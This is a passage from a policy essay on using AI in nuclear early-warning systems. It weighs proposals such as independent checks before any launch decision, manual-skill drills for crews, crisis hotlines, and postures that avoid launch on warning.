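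Her last point is also a problem for her proposal. If nobody can adequately test an AI warning system, reviewers may certify it without knowing whether it works, and the certificate could then lead officers to trust it more, even after the software had updated itself. But a review could still be useful without predicting how well the AI would perform in a nuclear war. An inspector tracing messages from one command post to another could have found the faulty circuit behind the June 1980 alarms. For each of a system's outputs, reviewers could also ask what evidence would show that it was wrong and whether officers could get that evidence in time. They could then give commanders, in peacetime, a list of the alarms that officers would be unable to check.

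To keep crews from losing the ability to check warnings at all, a government could have them work some shifts without the AI and score them on launches whose outcome became known. If crews sorted a tenth of the roughly 6,500 potential missile events each month by hand, they would handle about 650. Nearly all would be false tracks, so supervisors would have to mix in recordings of real launches.

This would cost money and slow the work. It might also encourage officers to overrule a machine that is better than they are, as the judges and probation officers did. The answer is to specify which skills to preserve. Officers need only keep the skills that crews used in 1980, and need not beat the machine at finding a faint plume. Practice would not restore any ability to check an alarm based on a pattern spread over thousands of reports.

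### Proposals that would limit an unchecked alarm

A government could accept that some AI outputs will stay uncheckable and keep them out of launch decisions. The Italian scientists' disarmament group USPID has expressed exceptionally grave concern to the United Nations about letting AI perform tasks that might directly or indirectly affect nuclear decisions. A ban on all such tasks would exclude useful filters and translation software along with dangerous forecasts. A narrower rule would forbid basing a launch on any assessment that officers have not independently checked. An officer who merely passed an assessment on would satisfy the existing promises but not this rule.

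Critics of the rule can point out that nobody can make a president forget an alarm, that the rule might throw away the only warning of a stealthy attack, and that an enemy who knew about it would try to destroy the second sensor first. These drawbacks are real but smaller than they look. The president could still respond to the alarm by taking shelter or starting a search for other evidence. In the earlier example, the machine's alarm justified a launch by itself only if the chance of attack had already reached about 9 percent. The rule forbids nothing a careful leader would do below that level, but above it the rule would prevent some justified launches. The resulting harm would depend on how well the country's forces could survive an attack.

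The rule is most valuable for forecasts. If a machine predicted that the enemy would attack next week, officers would have time to look for confirming signs, and a launch based on the prediction would start the war it was meant to pre-empt. Enforcing the rule would require every report to list the systems behind it. Otherwise a second analyst who had asked the same AI might count as the check. A president could still break the rule, because the authority to launch is his. But a planner could build it into the procedure by requiring the briefing officer, before presenting any option to launch, to tell him if there had been no independent check.

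Crisis hotlines provide a check from outside the warning system, because one government can ask the other what is happening. But an attacker would deny attacking. If a guilty government and an innocent one were equally likely to say "we have not launched", the denial would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

A call can still help. A government that has launched a test rocket, or lost control of a missile, has good reason to admit it and give details that radar can confirm. A caller with days to spare can ask for something hard to fake, such as sending missile units back to their bases under satellite observation. The 1983 Able Archer scare suggests how a call might have helped. Parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert, and the American general Leonard Perroots recommended not raising readiness in response. A later report by the president's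 intelligence advisers, which Sankaran quotes, called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". Perroots had acted on instinct, and reliable contact with Moscow could have given him information.

Hotlines do little good if nobody answers, or if the person who answers cannot speak for the leadership. The Pentagon's 2022 review described substantial American experience managing crises with Russia but little progress with China, despite consistent efforts. The channel with China is therefore weaker and less practiced. Regular test calls and advance notice of exercises would help, and neither requires an agreement about AI.

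Postures that do not require launch before impact would do most to reduce the problem, because a warhead's arrival would confirm an attack independently of any AI. The United States says it already has such a posture. According to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so, its forces can withstand an initial attack, and there would be time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* welcomes the ability to wait but objects that the whole force is still set up so that a president might have only ten minutes to decide. A president who had never practised waiting would probably follow the plan presented to him, regardless of the stated posture.

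India and others want states to take weapons off alert so that nobody can launch them quickly. The Pentagon rejected this for its land-based missiles in 2022. It argued that lower alert levels could tempt an enemy to attack, or to raise its own readiness to apply pressure. If both sides had taken their missiles off alert, the first to put them back on alert in a crisis would have an advantage, so each might hurry to be first.

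A strong objection to de-alerting is that states might race to restore their missiles' readiness, but this does not apply to a decision to wait. A president could keep his missiles ready and still order in peacetime that nobody present him with a launch option until officers had confirmed a nuclear detonation. The enemy would see no change in the missiles, so there would be no such race. The order would carry the usual risks of waiting, and it might weaken deterrence if the enemy learned of it and thought that a first strike could now succeed. Submarines at sea would limit this effect, since the enemy would still expect retaliation. The command system would also have to survive the strike, because submarines are useless if nobody can send them orders.

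Waiting is harder for a country with fewer forces that could survive a first strike. Su and her colleagues warn that governments that doubt their ability to retaliate after such a strike may adopt launch on warning, and that a rival's progress in AI could cause that doubt. If AI made submarines or mobile missiles easier to find, it would weaken the forces that allow a leader to wait. A state that wanted its rival to have time to check a false alarm would therefore have reason to leave those forces alone, even if its AI could track them.
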